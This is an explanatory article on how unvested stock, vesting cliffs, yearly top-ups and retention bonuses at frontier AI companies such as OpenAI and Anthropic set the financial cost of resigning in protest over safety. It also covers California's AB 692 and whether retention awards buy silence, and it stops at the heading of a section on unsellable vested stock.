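# Unvested stock and retention pay as a cost of resigning in protest from AI companies

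## How AI companies pay in stock and what a resignation can cost

Frontier AI companies, which build the most capable AI systems, pay their researchers partly in cash and partly in company stock. The best known are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude. Employees earn the stock over several years and normally lose whatever they haven't yet earned when they leave. Some employees have resigned because they thought their employer was handling the technology dangerously, and have said so publicly. Resigning may cost one researcher stock worth several years' salary and another almost nothing.

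Most of that variation comes from the difference between stock the employee has already earned and stock the company has only promised. A headline figure for what AI employees are "worth" can easily combine the two.

### The forms of stock pay

A *grant* is a company's promise to give an employee a set amount of stock in parts as they keep working. Each part *vests*, or becomes the employee's own, on a schedule that is usually monthly or quarterly, and the stock still to come is *unvested*. Many grants begin with a *cliff*, an initial period in which nothing vests, so an employee who leaves during it gets no stock. The standard start-up grant vests over four years with a one-year cliff, according to *OpenAI Eliminates the 1-Year Vesting Cliff for Employees* (Walker, 2025), written for Carta, a firm that keeps ownership records for private companies. On those terms, a new hire receives the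 first quarter of the grant after a year and the rest in small instalments.

Employees may vest in shares or in something similar, such as stock options. A *stock option* is the right to buy a share at a price the company sets when it grants the option, so it pays off only if the share price rises above that price. Anthropic's employees held about 1.8 billion options at an average price of $2.91, according to company regulatory filings cited in *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic's record IPO* (Cameron, 2026). Anthropic first sold shares to the public in November 2026, at $83 each. Someone with 10,000 vested options at the average price could therefore pay $29,100 for shares worth $830,000.

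A *restricted stock unit* is a promise to give an employee a free share once certain conditions are met. It keeps some value even if the share price falls. The employee must always stay for a set period, and private companies often add another condition, such as a public listing or a sale of the company.

For years, OpenAI used its own form of award, the *profit participation unit*, which gave the holder a claim on the company's future profits but no ownership. The units vested much as stock does, and employees who left forfeited their unvested units to OpenAI. Staff could sell vested units only in sale rounds that OpenAI hosted. People in the industry use "stock" and "equity" loosely for all of these awards, which does little harm if readers remember that the holder of an option must pay to turn it into shares.

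### One share, from promise to cash

Suppose a researcher receives a grant of 48,000 shares that vest over four years, a thousand for each month of work, with a one-year cliff. The thousand shares for the thirtieth month are only a promise until the end of that month, when they vest and the researcher owns them.

A researcher may own a share in a private company but be unable to sell it, because the stock doesn't trade on an exchange. Anthropic stated in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document that American regulators require before a listing, that its common stock had "no public market" before the November offering. Employees can sell shares when their company holds a tender offer, in which eligible holders may sell some of their stock, or after it lists on an exchange and any limits on staff sales expire.

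A resignation does something different at each of these stages.

| Stage of the share | What the employee has | Normal effect of resigning |
|---|---|---|
| Promised | A claim that depends on staying | The claim ends and the share stays with the company |
| Vested, not yet sellable | A share, or the right to buy one, with no market for it | The employee keeps it and goes on waiting for a chance to sell |
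| Sellable | A share with a market price | The employee keeps it and may sell |
| Sold | Cash | None |

Suppose the researcher resigns at the end of month thirty, when the share price is $50, having sold 10,000 vested shares in an earlier tender offer at $40. The researcher forfeits the 18,000 unvested shares, worth $900,000 at the current price, but keeps another 20,000 vested shares, worth $1 million on paper, and the $400,000 from the tender offer, less tax. A journalist who valued every share the researcher held or expected just before resigning would get $1.9 million, more than double the value of the forfeited shares. Even the $900,000 overstates the loss in one respect, because the next job will pay something too. The *forfeiture cost* is what remains after subtracting that pay.

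Former employees do keep and sell vested stock. In August 2026, OpenAI bought back almost $7 billion of it from current and former staff without bringing in outside investors, according to *OpenAI выкупила у сотрудников акции почти на $7 млрд* (Darth Sahara, 2026), published on the Russian technology site iXBT. Much stock has already been sold, which puts it in the last row of the table. *AI liquidity* (Wilson, 2026) put the amount that OpenAI and Anthropic staff had cashed out at US$14 billion. An ordinary resignation does not affect that money, and an employee who has sold enough stock may be able to leave without worrying much about the rest.

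The table describes the normal case, but there are exceptions. Employees who leave with vested options often have only a few months to buy the shares before the options expire, and they may have to pay a large sum for stock that has no market. Some contracts also allow a clawback, in which the company takes back pay or stock that the employee has already received or earned. Some exit agreements have made even vested stock conditional on what the departing employee signs.

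### What counts as a protest resignation

A *protest resignation* means leaving a job mainly because one objects to the employer's conduct, and saying so publicly. The definition requires a public statement because outsiders cannot otherwise identify these resignations. A researcher who leaves over safety but tells nobody outside the company gives up just as much stock, yet will be missing from any list of protest resignations. The definition says "mainly" because people can have several motives. Someone alarmed by a company's conduct may also be exhausted or have an attractive offer from elsewhere, and only that person knows which reason was decisive.

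Under an ordinary stock plan, an employee who resigns in protest forfeits the same unvested stock as someone with the same grant who quits on the same day for any other reason. Comparing a protest resignation with other ways of leaving or objecting therefore means comparing the choices involved and what happens afterwards.

A dismissed employee normally loses unvested stock too, but the loss doesn't show how strong their convictions were, because they didn't choose to leave. Dismissal can cost an employee less than resigning, since companies sometimes allow extra vesting as part of a severance deal.

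Someone who moves to a rival for better pay leaves by choice and forfeits the same unvested stock. But the rival can replace it with a new grant, and has good reason to if it badly wants the person, who may then lose no money or even gain some. A researcher who publicly condemns one AI company and joins another has still resigned in protest if the objection was the main reason, but giving up the stock is weaker evidence of sincerity when a new grant is waiting.

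A whistleblower can report wrongdoing to a regulator, a board or the press while keeping the job, and their stock continues to vest. They risk losing their unvested stock if the company retaliates by firing them, whereas someone who resigns accepts that loss as certain. A person can also do both, for example by resigning and then disclosing what they saw.

### Why companies make employees wait

Vesting is far older than the dispute over AI safety, and companies adopted it for commercial reasons, most obviously to keep employees. Each month, someone with a large unvested grant has a reason to stay for another. Walker describes the cliff as a retention device that technology start-ups have relied on for decades. It can also deter recruits. The Decoder's *OpenAI drops equity waiting period to encourage risk-taking* reports that OpenAI scrapped its cliff in December 2025, partly to ease new employees'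 fear of being laid off before they received their first batch of shares. Walker interprets this as a sign that the company was more worried about missing out on talent than about someone leaving after six months with a considerable sum.

Paying in stock also saves cash. The Decoder put OpenAI's expected stock pay for 2025 at around $6 billion, nearly half of its projected revenue, and a company that spends heavily on computing would struggle to pay that much in cash. Existing shareholders bear the cost instead, because each new share reduces the percentage of the company they own. Some of the saving is temporary, since OpenAI spends cash when it buys back employees' stock with its own funds, though it can choose when to do so.

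The remaining reason is to tie pay to results. Employees who hold stock gain when the company prospers, and the gap between $2.91 and $83 at Anthropic shows how large that gain can be. One researcher's work may hardly move the share price in a firm of several thousand people, but the researcher still has a financial interest in it. That interest continues after resignation if they keep vested stock, so publicly denouncing the company could reduce the value of their own savings.

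### How large stock pay has become

OpenAI's stock pay averaged about $1.5 million per employee in 2025, across a staff of roughly 4,000, according to Fortune (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal. That is about 34 times what large technology companies typically paid before going public, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's stock compensation averages $1.5 million per employee*. Stock pay equaled 46.2% of OpenAI's revenue, compared with an average of about 6% at 18 technology companies. The $1.5 million figure comes from financial projections that OpenAI shared with investors, as Quartz noted, and it is a mean, which a small number of very large packages can pull well above what most employees receive.

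Accounts for OpenAI's British subsidiary support the same conclusion and are more reliable, since the company had to file them with the official register. *Staff at OpenAI's UK arm cost £2.3m each on average in 2025* (Ingham, 2026) reports that the subsidiary employed an average of 110 people that year and spent £258 million on them, about £2.3 million each. The Chinese financial site 东方财富网 reported in *OpenAI英国员工去年人均薪酬逾230万英镑 近七成为股权奖励* (2026) that this included about £87.3 million in wages and £168 million in share awards. That is roughly £0.8 million in wages and £1.5 million in stock per person, so about two-thirds of these employees' pay came in a form that normally depends on staying at the company.

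The figures for Anthropic are of another kind. They measure what employees have accumulated over all their years at the company, where the OpenAI figures measure a single year's pay. At the offering price of $83, Anthropic's 5,300 employees held an estimated $232 billion, or about $44 million each, according to Fore (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO is set to make the average employee*. The average again misleads. An outside estimate that Cameron cites has up to 2,800 employees holding more than $10 million, which leaves nearly half the staff below that mark. At the top, 598 people other than the founders had at least $100 million, by the estimate in Fore (2026), in *There are now more centimillionaires at Anthropic than all of L.A.*

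The $44 million average for Anthropic employees probably counts all outstanding awards, vested and unvested, and an employee who resigns loses only the unvested part. Besides the 1.8 billion options, Cameron lists more than 1.1 billion other stock awards in employees' hands. At $83 a share, the options are worth about $144 billion after subtracting the $2.91 a share that holders must pay, and the other awards are worth about $91 billion. The total of $235 billion almost exactly matches the published estimate. Employees could not sell all of their vested stock immediately either. Those other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their stock on the first day of trading and a further 35% after the company reported its 2026 earnings.

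The value of a forfeited grant also changes with the share price. Anthropic's shares closed at $97.17 on their first day of trading and had fallen to around $88 by the following Monday, Fore reported. An employee with 10,000 unvested restricted stock units would therefore have forfeited about $90,000 less by resigning that Monday than on the first day. The amount forfeited varies much more between employees. An early hire with $100 million in fully vested stock could resign and forfeit nothing, while a recent hire with $1 million in unvested stock would lose all of it.

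## Vesting schedules and cliffs: the cost of leaving on a given day

A recent hire who walks away from $1 million in unvested stock isn't necessarily $1 million poorer. Most of that stock was pay for work the person hasn't done and now won't do, and another employer will probably pay for their work in those months. The forfeiture cost allows for this:

> forfeiture cost = S − N

S is the value of the stock that would have vested between the day the person leaves and the day they would otherwise have left. N is what the next job pays over the same period, minus the salary the person would have earned by staying. If the next job pays less than the old salary, N is negative, and the cost of resigning exceeds the value of the stock. S and N should both be before tax or both after tax.

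How much stock a person gives up by resigning depends on how long they would otherwise have stayed, which is easy to overlook. A researcher with two years of vesting left who was going to leave in six months anyway gives up six months of stock by resigning today. A colleague with an identical grant who meant to stay for both years gives up four times as much. Their unvested balances are the same, and the balance is usually the most that anyone outside the company can learn. Only the person leaving knows how long they had planned to stay, and even they may not be sure.

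### Why the headline value overstates the loss

The total value of someone's unvested stock overstates what they lose by resigning, because it leaves out the work they would have had to do for the stock and whatever they will earn by doing something else. Counting the whole amount as a loss is like saying that an engineer who leaves a job with a $400,000 salary has forfeited $1.6 million because the next four years would have paid that much.

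Published totals can include much of this unearned pay. The estimate of $44 million per Anthropic employee includes about 1.03 billion restricted stock units, none of which had met their service condition on the first day of trading (Ward, *Anthropic's IPO Price Values Employee Equity Pool at $232.5 Billion*, 2026). Staff would therefore have lost about $85 billion of the total, or $16 million per employee, by leaving that day.

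The options are harder to classify because the count includes both unvested options and vested ones whose holders have not yet bought the shares. The total also does not subtract the approximately $5.2 billion that holders would have to pay for their shares, and it omits shares that employees already own. It therefore does not measure what Anthropic's staff own or what they would lose by resigning.

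An employee can still lose a lot of money by leaving. Leaving before a cliff can mean losing pay for work already done. If the share price has risen since the company set the grant's size, each remaining month of vesting pays far more than the company originally offered, and probably more than another employer would. The next job may also be at a university, charity or government department, which pays much less.

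### Leaving before a cliff

Suppose an employee has a $2 million grant, made up of 40,000 shares at $50 each, that vests evenly over 48 months. If the share price stays at $50, the employee earns about $41,700 of stock for each month of work.

A researcher who leaves after five months under a six-month cliff loses all the stock for those months, worth about $208,000. After eleven months under a twelve-month cliff, the loss is about $458,000. If the grant has no cliff and vests monthly, the researcher keeps the stock for each completed month and loses at most a few weeks' worth for an unfinished one.

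| Months worked before leaving | Stock lost for finished work: no cliff | Six-month cliff | Twelve-month cliff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | $0 | $125,000 | $125,000 |
| 5 | $0 | $208,000 | $208,000 |
| 6 | $0 | $0 | $250,000 |
| 11 | $0 | $0 | $458,000 |
| 12 | $0 | $0 | $0 |

The next employer's normal pay may make up for the part of the unvested balance tied to future months, but it doesn't replace stock for months the researcher has already worked. An employer that badly wants the researcher might cover that loss with a signing bonus, but a small charity is unlikely to.

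A cliff makes the last month before it worth far more than an ordinary month, which gives anyone thinking of resigning then a financial reason to wait. Under a six-month cliff, a researcher who has worked five months can collect $250,000 of stock by staying for one more. Under a twelve-month cliff, completing the twelfth month brings in $500,000, twelve times what an ordinary month earns.

Someone who puts off a protest resignation for a month until their stock vests must spend that month contributing to work they think is dangerous. If they wanted to leave in response to a particular event, such as the release of a model they considered unsafe, the public may have lost interest by the time the stock vests. Still, if the cliff is only a month or two away, it seems more likely to delay a protest resignation than to prevent it. A twelve-month cliff is a stronger deterrent in the early months,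 when the wait is long.

The interval between vesting dates has a similar effect on a smaller scale. If the example grant vested quarterly, a researcher who left two months into a quarter would lose those two months' stock, about $83,000. If it vested once a year, the researcher could lose up to eleven months' stock by leaving in any year of the grant, as under a twelve-month cliff.

### When the share price has changed

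Once the researcher is past the cliff, the share price has the largest influence on the cost of leaving. Companies commonly set a grant in dollars, then convert it to a fixed number of shares at the current price. After 24 months, the researcher in the example has 20,000 unvested shares. They were worth $1 million at the original price of $50, but if the price has tripled to $150, they are worth $3 million.

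Suppose the researcher would otherwise have stayed for the remaining two years, and the next job pays the same salary plus $1 million in stock or bonuses over that time. The forfeiture cost is then $2 million. This cost would be very different at other share prices.

| Share price at month 24 | Value of the 20,000 unvested shares | Forfeiture cost |
|---|---|---|
| $25 | $500,000 | −$500,000 (a gain) |
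| $50 | $1 million | $0 |
| $100 | $2 million | $1 million |
| $150 | $3 million | $2 million |
| $500 | $10 million | $9 million |

If the share price has not changed, the researcher can leave half of a $2 million grant behind and lose nothing, because the new job pays as well as the old one. If the price has fallen, the researcher gains by resigning. Large losses occur when the price has risen, because a new employer will pay the going rate for a researcher but has no reason to match the gains on another company's shares.

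The going rate can also rise. Walker wrote in December 2025 that start-up pay for AI and machine-learning engineers had risen by more than 30% in twelve months. If the next job's $1 million became $1.3 million, the cost of leaving at a share price of $150 would fall from $2 million to $1.7 million. A strong job market therefore lowers the cost of leaving, but share prices at the leading AI companies have risen much faster than wages.

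At Anthropic, the extreme case, options to buy $2 million of shares at employees' average exercise price would have been worth about $55 million at the offering, after paying for the shares. But few people could have forfeited close to that much by resigning in November 2026, because the options with the lowest exercise prices presumably belonged mostly to long-serving employees, who would have already vested many of them.

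As the share price rises, each unvested share is worth more, but fewer shares remain unvested as the grant vests. The person with the most to lose by leaving is therefore about halfway through a grant, rather than a new recruit or a veteran. If the price in the example rose at a steady rate that tripled it every two years, the unvested stock would be worth $2 million at the start, $2.6 million after one year, $3 million after two, $2.6 million after three and nothing after four.

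These calculations use the share price on the day of leaving. For a listed company that price is public, though it can move a lot within a day. Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 on their first day of trading, as Cameron reported, and closed about 13% lower. A private company's employees must use the price from the last tender offer or funding round, which may be months out of date.

Anyone judging how much a person was willing to sacrifice by resigning should use the share price at the time. Someone who left 20,000 shares behind at $150 gave up $3 million of stock and a chance of more. If the price later doubles, staying would have brought in $6 million, but the person couldn't have known that when they resigned.

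An employee may also value the unvested shares at less than the market does. The $1 million from the next job might be mostly cash, while the $3 million depends on one company's share price in a volatile industry. A cautious person would accept less than $3 million in cash for the shares, though someone who expects the company to dominate the world economy would want more. Someone who resigns because they think AI companies are heading for disaster might put a low value on shares that vest in three years.

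### A lower-paid next job

The next employer in the example pays an extra $1 million over two years, so in practice it would be another AI company or a large technology firm. Many people who resign over safety want to leave the technology industry.

A lower salary can add noticeably to the cost of leaving. Fore (2026), in *Anthropic's potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires*, reported that Anthropic was offering staff software engineers base salaries of $320,000 to $405,000 in August 2026. Suppose the researcher earns $360,000 and moves to a charity that pays $160,000 and offers no stock. Over two years, the researcher loses $400,000 in salary on top of the forfeited stock. At a share price of $150, the total cost is $3.4 million, compared with $2 million for moving to another AI company. If the researcher takes both years off instead, the total is $3.72 million, although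 they also get two years of free time.

The financial cost of resigning in protest therefore depends partly on what the person objects to. Someone who objects to one company's conduct can join a competitor and recover much of the loss. But if they believe that no company should be building these systems, they can't join a competitor without appearing to abandon that argument, and have to find work in a field that pays much less. For this reason alone, the losses of two researchers who have the same grant and resign on the same day could differ by more than $1 million.

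### Yearly top-up grants

With a single grant, the researcher in the example is fully vested after four years and can then resign without forfeiting any stock. Large technology companies commonly prevent this by giving employees another grant each year, often called a refresher, with its own vesting schedule.

Suppose the company adds $500,000 of stock on each anniversary of the researcher's start date, that every top-up vests over the following 48 months, and that the share price stays at $50.

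| Months worked | Unvested balance with the first grant only | Unvested balance just after that year's top-up |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | $1.5 million | $2 million |
| 24 | $1 million | $1.88 million |
| 36 | $500,000 | $1.63 million |
| 48 | $0 | $1.25 million |
| 60 | $0 | $1.25 million |

From the fourth anniversary onwards, the unvested balance falls to $750,000 over each year and returns to $1.25 million with the next top-up. The researcher can never resign without forfeiting unvested stock. Each top-up is only a quarter the size of the first grant, but four are always vesting at once.

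Top-ups also make the unvested balance a less reliable guide to S in the formula. Suppose a researcher has just received the month-24 top-up and intends to stay until month 48. The balance of $1.88 million includes $375,000 that wouldn't vest until after the researcher had left anyway. It leaves out $125,000 that would have come from the month-36 top-up, which the company hasn't awarded yet. Leaving now therefore means giving up stock worth about $1.63 million. A careful person would discount the $125,000 a little, because the company hasn't promised future top-ups.

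Even with top-ups, the end of the first grant affects the cost of resigning. The researcher's stock pay rises from $500,000 in the first year to $875,000 in the fourth, when the original grant and three top-ups are all vesting, then drops back to $500,000 in the fifth. A new employer can match the fifth year's stock pay much more easily than the fourth's, so the fourth anniversary is a comparatively cheap time to resign.

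This drop is steeper if the share price has risen. A $500,000 top-up is 10,000 shares at $50 but only about 3,300 at $150. After a boom, the unvested stock that keeps a long-serving employee from leaving comes mainly from old grants, and once those vest, new grants at the higher price fall well short of replacing them. To keep such employees, a company has to give them much larger top-ups or a special award.

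### How AI companies have changed their cliffs

OpenAI used to have the standard twelve-month cliff. It shortened the cliff to six months in April 2025 and told staff in December that it was abolishing the cliff, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to End Equity Vesting Period for Employees, WSJ Says* (2025). On the $2 million example grant, the April change reduced the most a new employee could lose for completed months of work from $458,000 to $208,000. The December change reduced it to nothing, assuming monthly vesting.

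Fidji Simo, OpenAI's applications chief, told staff the decision was meant to encourage new employees to take risks. In *Amid talent war, OpenAI ends new hire vesting restriction*, Nusca (2025), like Walker, attributes it to competition for AI researchers, which had given recruits the power to demand better terms. The two explanations are compatible, since a recruit choosing between offers will prefer the one that pays even if the job goes badly.

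Neither account connects the change with protest resignations, but the change lowers their cost because stock that vests from the start belongs to the employee however the job ends. It also gives some protection to new hires who are dismissed for objecting from inside the company. Someone dismissed after five months on the example grant would now keep $208,000 of stock that they would have lost under the old rules.

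According to the same reports, Elon Musk's AI company xAI made a similar change in the summer of 2025. They don't specify whether xAI shortened its cliff or removed it. If the cliff was only shortened, someone leaving after five months could still lose the whole $208,000.

Anthropic still had a six-month cliff in September 2026, according to Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just resigned after four months there and was interviewed in *Scoop* (Mills, 2026). Coxon was describing the terms of a recent hire, so this is good evidence for people who joined in 2026 and weaker evidence for those with older or individually negotiated contracts. Nine months after OpenAI abolished its cliff, Anthropic, its closest competitor, could apparently recruit without doing the same, perhaps because candidates expected Anthropic's stock to be so valuable that a six-month wait hardly mattered.

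Meta and Google's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, compete with OpenAI for researchers. Nusca and The Decoder both name Google and Meta as rivals in the contest that led OpenAI to act, but neither gives the two companies' vesting terms. Walker expected most start-ups to keep the traditional cliff. They have less money to compete with, and their stock is harder to sell than OpenAI's.

### Why dropping a cliff helps only new staff

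OpenAI's vesting cliff applied only during an employee's first six months, or first twelve under the older version, so abolishing it changed nothing for most existing employees.

A cliff delays the first shares and then vests all the delayed shares at once, so two grants that differ only in their cliffs are identical from the cliff date onwards. In the example grant, the researcher has vested 20,000 shares after 24 months and has 20,000 still to come, whether or not the grant began with a cliff. With the share price at $150 and a next job worth $1 million, resigning at that point costs $2 million in either case.

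Even for a new hire, abolishing the cliff saves only part of the stock they would lose by resigning. Someone who resigns after five months without a cliff keeps about $208,000 of stock but forfeits the other 43 months of the grant, worth about $1.8 million at the original price. A next job that pays as well as the old one would make up for those 43 months, so abolishing the cliff would remove the entire forfeiture cost, but most of the cost would remain if the next job were at a charity.

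The employees who have been at a company longest gain nothing when it abolishes its cliff, and they are often the ones best placed to judge its conduct. They may have watched it make and break commitments over several years, and the public may take their objections more seriously than a recent hire's. How much they would lose by resigning depends on the share price, the size of their top-ups and the pay in their next job, and abolishing the cliff need not change any of these.

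## Retention bonuses and special grants

A company worried about losing an employee can offer a *retention grant*, extra cash or stock paid on condition that they stay until a stated date. Anyone who resigns before that date loses the grant along with their ordinary unvested stock. How much the grant adds to the cost of resigning, and for how long, depends on when the company pays it.

### Three ways to pay someone for staying

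Suppose a company sets aside $1.2 million to keep a researcher for two years. It could pay the whole sum at the end, provided the researcher still works there. It could pay upfront and require a researcher who leaves early to repay either the full amount or a share proportional to the time remaining. Or it could grant $1.2 million of stock that vests in eight quarterly installments.

The table gives the cost of leaving under each design for a researcher who would otherwise have stayed the full two years.

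| Months since the award | Cash paid at the end | Cash paid at once, repayable in full | Cash paid at once, repayable in proportion | Stock vesting quarterly, steady share price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1.2 million | $1.2 million | $1.2 million | $1.2 million |
| 6 | $1.2 million | $1.2 million | $900,000 | $900,000 |
| 12 | $1.2 million | $1.2 million | $600,000 | $600,000 |
| 18 | $1.2 million | $1.2 million | $300,000 | $300,000 |
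| 23 | $1.2 million | $1.2 million | $50,000 | $150,000 |
| 24 | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |

A cash bonus paid at the end of the retention period works like a long vesting cliff. With a month to go, the researcher can earn $1.2 million by waiting. The value of the stock the researcher would forfeit by resigning falls each quarter as shares vest, unless the share price rises enough to offset the vesting.

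The designs also differ for a researcher who was going to leave at month 18 anyway. Resigning at month 12 instead costs them two quarterly installments of the stock grant, worth $300,000, but none of the cash due at month 24.

Repaying a bonus is usually harder than forfeiting unvested stock of the same value, although the table counts them equally. Forfeiting stock takes no cash, but a researcher who has used a repayable bonus to buy a house has to find the money, perhaps just as their salary stops, and may own little besides shares in a private company that they cannot yet sell.

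Tax makes this worse. If tax takes 45% of the $1.2 million, the researcher receives $660,000. If the contract requires repayment of the full pre-tax amount, a researcher who leaves at month 12 owes $540,000 more than they received. Under proportional repayment, they would still owe more than they received if they left in the first ten months. They may get some of the tax back later, but the employer could demand repayment before then.

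### Awards at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

In August 2025, OpenAI announced the largest retention award on record at an AI company by number of recipients. The day before the release of GPT-5, chief executive Sam Altman told staff that researchers and software engineers in several divisions, including applied engineering, scaling and safety, would receive a "special one-time award". Alex Heath of The Verge obtained the message, and Digitpatrox's *OpenAI gives some employees a 'special' multimillion-dollar bonus* reproduces his account. About 1,000 people qualified, roughly a third of the full-time workforce.

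The most sought-after researchers were to receive mid-single-digit millions of dollars, and engineers hundreds of thousands on average. OpenAI would pay quarterly for two years, in cash, stock or a mix, as each employee preferred. Payments on that schedule should end around mid-2027, though no exact dates are public.

Because they are paid quarterly, these awards most closely resemble the stock grant in the example. A researcher with a $4 million award would receive $500,000 a quarter and, assuming that payments stop when employment does, would give up $2 million by leaving after a year. An engineer with $400,000 would give up $200,000. For those who chose stock, the cost of leaving could also grow. OpenAI's shares had sold for $274 in a funding round that valued the company at $300 billion, and Bloomberg was reporting that a coming tender offer might value it at $500 billion. A rise to $500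 billion would have made the remaining instalments about two-thirds more valuable if OpenAI fixed the number of shares in August 2025, but would have made no difference if it converted each instalment at the price on the day of payment.

For many engineers the award was still small compared with their ordinary stock. An award of $400,000 over two years comes to $200,000 a year, while the company's stock pay averaged about $1.5 million per employee in 2025. Even an engineer who received half that average would have had far more to lose in ordinary stock than in the special award.

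OpenAI had already made bigger offers to a few individuals. *OpenAI, Google, xAI vie for superstar AI talent*, a May 2025 Reuters story in Gulf Times, describes several top researchers who had shown interest in joining Safe Superintelligence, the company OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever founded after leaving. Two people told Reuters that OpenAI offered these researchers $2 million to stay, plus at least $20 million in additional equity. Some had to stay only one more year to receive the whole bonus. Researchers with offers from Eleven Labs, another AI company, got at least $1 million.

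The $2 million cash bonus required staying only one year, but the equity may have given these people a reason to stay much longer. If $20 million of stock vested evenly over four years, a researcher who collected the bonus and left after one year would still forfeit $15 million.

According to the same story, Google DeepMind gave AI researchers stock outside its normal annual cycle and cut the vesting period on some packages from four years to three. Faster vesting makes an offer more attractive, but the incentive to stay ends sooner. With a $12 million grant, each year of work earns $4 million instead of $3 million, while the stock left unvested after two years falls from $6 million to $4 million. On the shorter schedule, someone who resigns in the first few months of a year therefore forgoes more pay for that year, but someone who resigns late in the grant forfeits less stock.

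Publicly documented awards from 2026 are much scarcer. No award tied to a public listing appears to have been made public, at Anthropic or elsewhere. A company about to list may need such awards less, since its ordinary stock already gives employees a reason to stay. That stock also attracts recruits. *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (Axios, 2026) reports that some researchers wanted equity in Anthropic or OpenAI before a possible listing.

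None of the published accounts of these awards mentions an exception for someone who resigns over safety. The contracts are private, so an individual may have negotiated one, but the ordinary rule would treat a researcher who leaves in protest the same as one who leaves for Meta.

### California's restrictions on repayment

Many frontier AI employees work in California, where a law that took effect on January 1, 2026 restricts one of the three designs. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 692* (2025), usually called AB 692, applies to employment contracts made on or after that date. It prohibits terms that require a worker to pay a debt because the job has ended, allow the employer to start or resume collecting a debt for that reason, or impose a "penalty, fee, or cost" on the worker for leaving. The bill defines debt to include personal property as well as money.

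Bonuses paid at the start of a job are exempt if they do not depend on specific job performance and meet five conditions:

- The repayment terms are in a separate agreement from the main employment contract.
- The employer tells the worker that they may consult a lawyer and gives them at least five business days to do so before signing.
- The employer charges no interest and reduces the repayment in proportion to the time served, over a retention period of two years at most.
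- The worker can choose to receive the money at the end of that period instead, with no duty to repay anything.
- Repayment falls due only if the worker chooses to leave or the employer dismisses them for misconduct.

A new recruit with the $1.2 million bonus would therefore owe at most $600,000 after a year. The exemption does not depend on a worker's reasons for resigning, so someone who resigns because the company broke a safety commitment owes the same as someone who resigns to travel. A researcher dismissed for objecting internally owes nothing unless the company can show misconduct, an exception that could matter to someone who disclosed confidential documents.

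The exemption covers only payments made "at the outset of employment". An upfront retention bonus for an existing employee falls outside it, and the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *California Claws Back* (2025) concludes that employers cannot require repayment of such a bonus on any terms. The firm suggests that employers pay in instalments or withhold the money until the retention date. OpenAI's August 2025 awards already used instalments, so the law would have given the company little reason to design them differently.

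Under the law, someone thinking of resigning in protest no longer risks a debt they cannot pay, but the law doesn't limit how much a company can make them lose by leaving. If an employer replaces a $1.2 million bonus that is repayable in proportion to the time remaining with one paid at the end of two years, leaving at month 23 costs $1.2 million instead of $50,000.

A worker subject to a banned term can sue for their actual losses or $5,000, whichever is greater, plus legal fees. For a researcher with a seven-figure bonus, it matters more that the term is void, so the company cannot enforce it. According to Greenberg Traurig, employers would also struggle to avoid the ban by choosing another state's law, unless the employee's own lawyer took part in the negotiation. Star researchers are more likely than most workers to have a lawyer, so the protection may be weakest for the people with the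 largest bonuses. The firm notes, however, that no court has settled whether employers can still use this exception.

Lawyers disagree slightly over whether AB 692 applies to older contracts that are amended or renewed from 2026 onwards. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Drafting Repayment Agreements Under California's AB 692* (2026) advises that any such amendment or renewal must comply. A&O Shearman's *AB 692* treats this as uncertain but acknowledges a serious argument for it. The bill refers only to contracts "entered into" from that date and does not mention amendments, which favours A&O Shearman's reading.

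AB 692's effective date may also have changed. The California legislature later passed AB 1697, which would amend the law to postpone that date by a year. When Rosenquist wrote *California's TRAP Reset*, the bill was awaiting Governor Gavin Newsom's decision, and Rosenquist expected him to sign it. AB 692 had by then been in force for months, so a postponement could leave the status of repayment terms agreed during 2026 in doubt.

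AB 692 probably does not cover ordinary unvested stock. It never mentions stock or vesting, and its prohibitions concern payments from the worker to the employer, whereas an employee who forfeits unvested stock pays nothing. A&O Shearman also cites *Schachter v. Citigroup*, a 2009 California Supreme Court decision, for the principle that pay conditional on continued work is not earned until the employee has done the work.

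It is less clear whether AB 692 protects vested stock. A&O Shearman thinks the ban might apply if a company withholds an award an employee has already earned because that employee leaves. The firm sees similar doubt about a company's right to buy back a leaver's shares and about clawbacks triggered by what someone does after leaving. A court could treat either as a penalty for ending the job. No court appears to have decided the point, so an employee could not safely count on AB 692 to protect vested stock.

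### Whether the awards buy silence

Some people suspect that companies pay these sums to keep employees from speaking out. A commenter on Slashdot's *OpenAI Pays Bonuses Ranging Up To Millions of Dollars To 1,000 Researchers* wondered whether OpenAI wanted its staff to "look the other way" if its systems harmed society. The commenter gave no evidence, but the suspicion is reasonable enough to test against what is known about the awards.

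Competition for staff explains the details of the awards much better than an attempt to buy silence does. Altman attributed the August awards to "the movement in the market". His word alone proves little, since an employer would be unlikely to admit to buying silence, but events support it. Meta had hired several important OpenAI researchers in the preceding weeks, and xAI was making aggressive offers to others. OpenAI gave its larger individual awards to people who were considering particular rivals, and Google DeepMind, facing the same competition, improved its own terms.

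The eligibility rules also suggest that OpenAI meant the bonuses to keep staff from leaving for rivals, not to suppress criticism. A company trying to suppress criticism would concentrate its money on people who knew something damaging, including policy staff and others of little value to a competitor. OpenAI chose researchers and software engineers, and paid the most to those its rivals most wanted. Its safety researchers qualified, but so did the people who build its products, who were much less obviously likely to cause trouble. The published accounts do not mention any promise of silence. Employees who resigned would lose the remaining instalments whether or not they then criticised the company, and those who stayed would still receive them after speaking up, provided they kept their jobs.

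That proviso means the suspicion is partly right. An employee who fears dismissal has more reason to keep quiet when $2 million is still to come, whatever the company's motive for promising it. The offers to people interested in Safe Superintelligence are also hard to explain in purely commercial terms, since the stated focus on safety at Sutskever's company may have attracted some of those researchers. A single payment from OpenAI could have countered a rival's offer and kept a worried employee from leaving.

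These payments do not keep everyone from leaving. Axios described researchers moving repeatedly between the leading companies in the summer of 2026 despite enormous pay, including Noam Shazeer, who left Google for OpenAI, and the Nobel laureate John Jumper, who left Google for Anthropic. Researchers told Axios that they also cared about computing power and influence over what they built. Noam Brown, who joined OpenAI in 2023, told Reuters that OpenAI's offer had not been his best financially.

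But those moves were between AI companies, which can afford to replace the pay a recruit forfeits, while a charity cannot. An award that OpenAI designed to stop Meta from hiring its staff can therefore fail to do so, and someone who resigns in protest and leaves the industry would still lose all the remaining instalments.

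## Vested stock that cannot yet be sold

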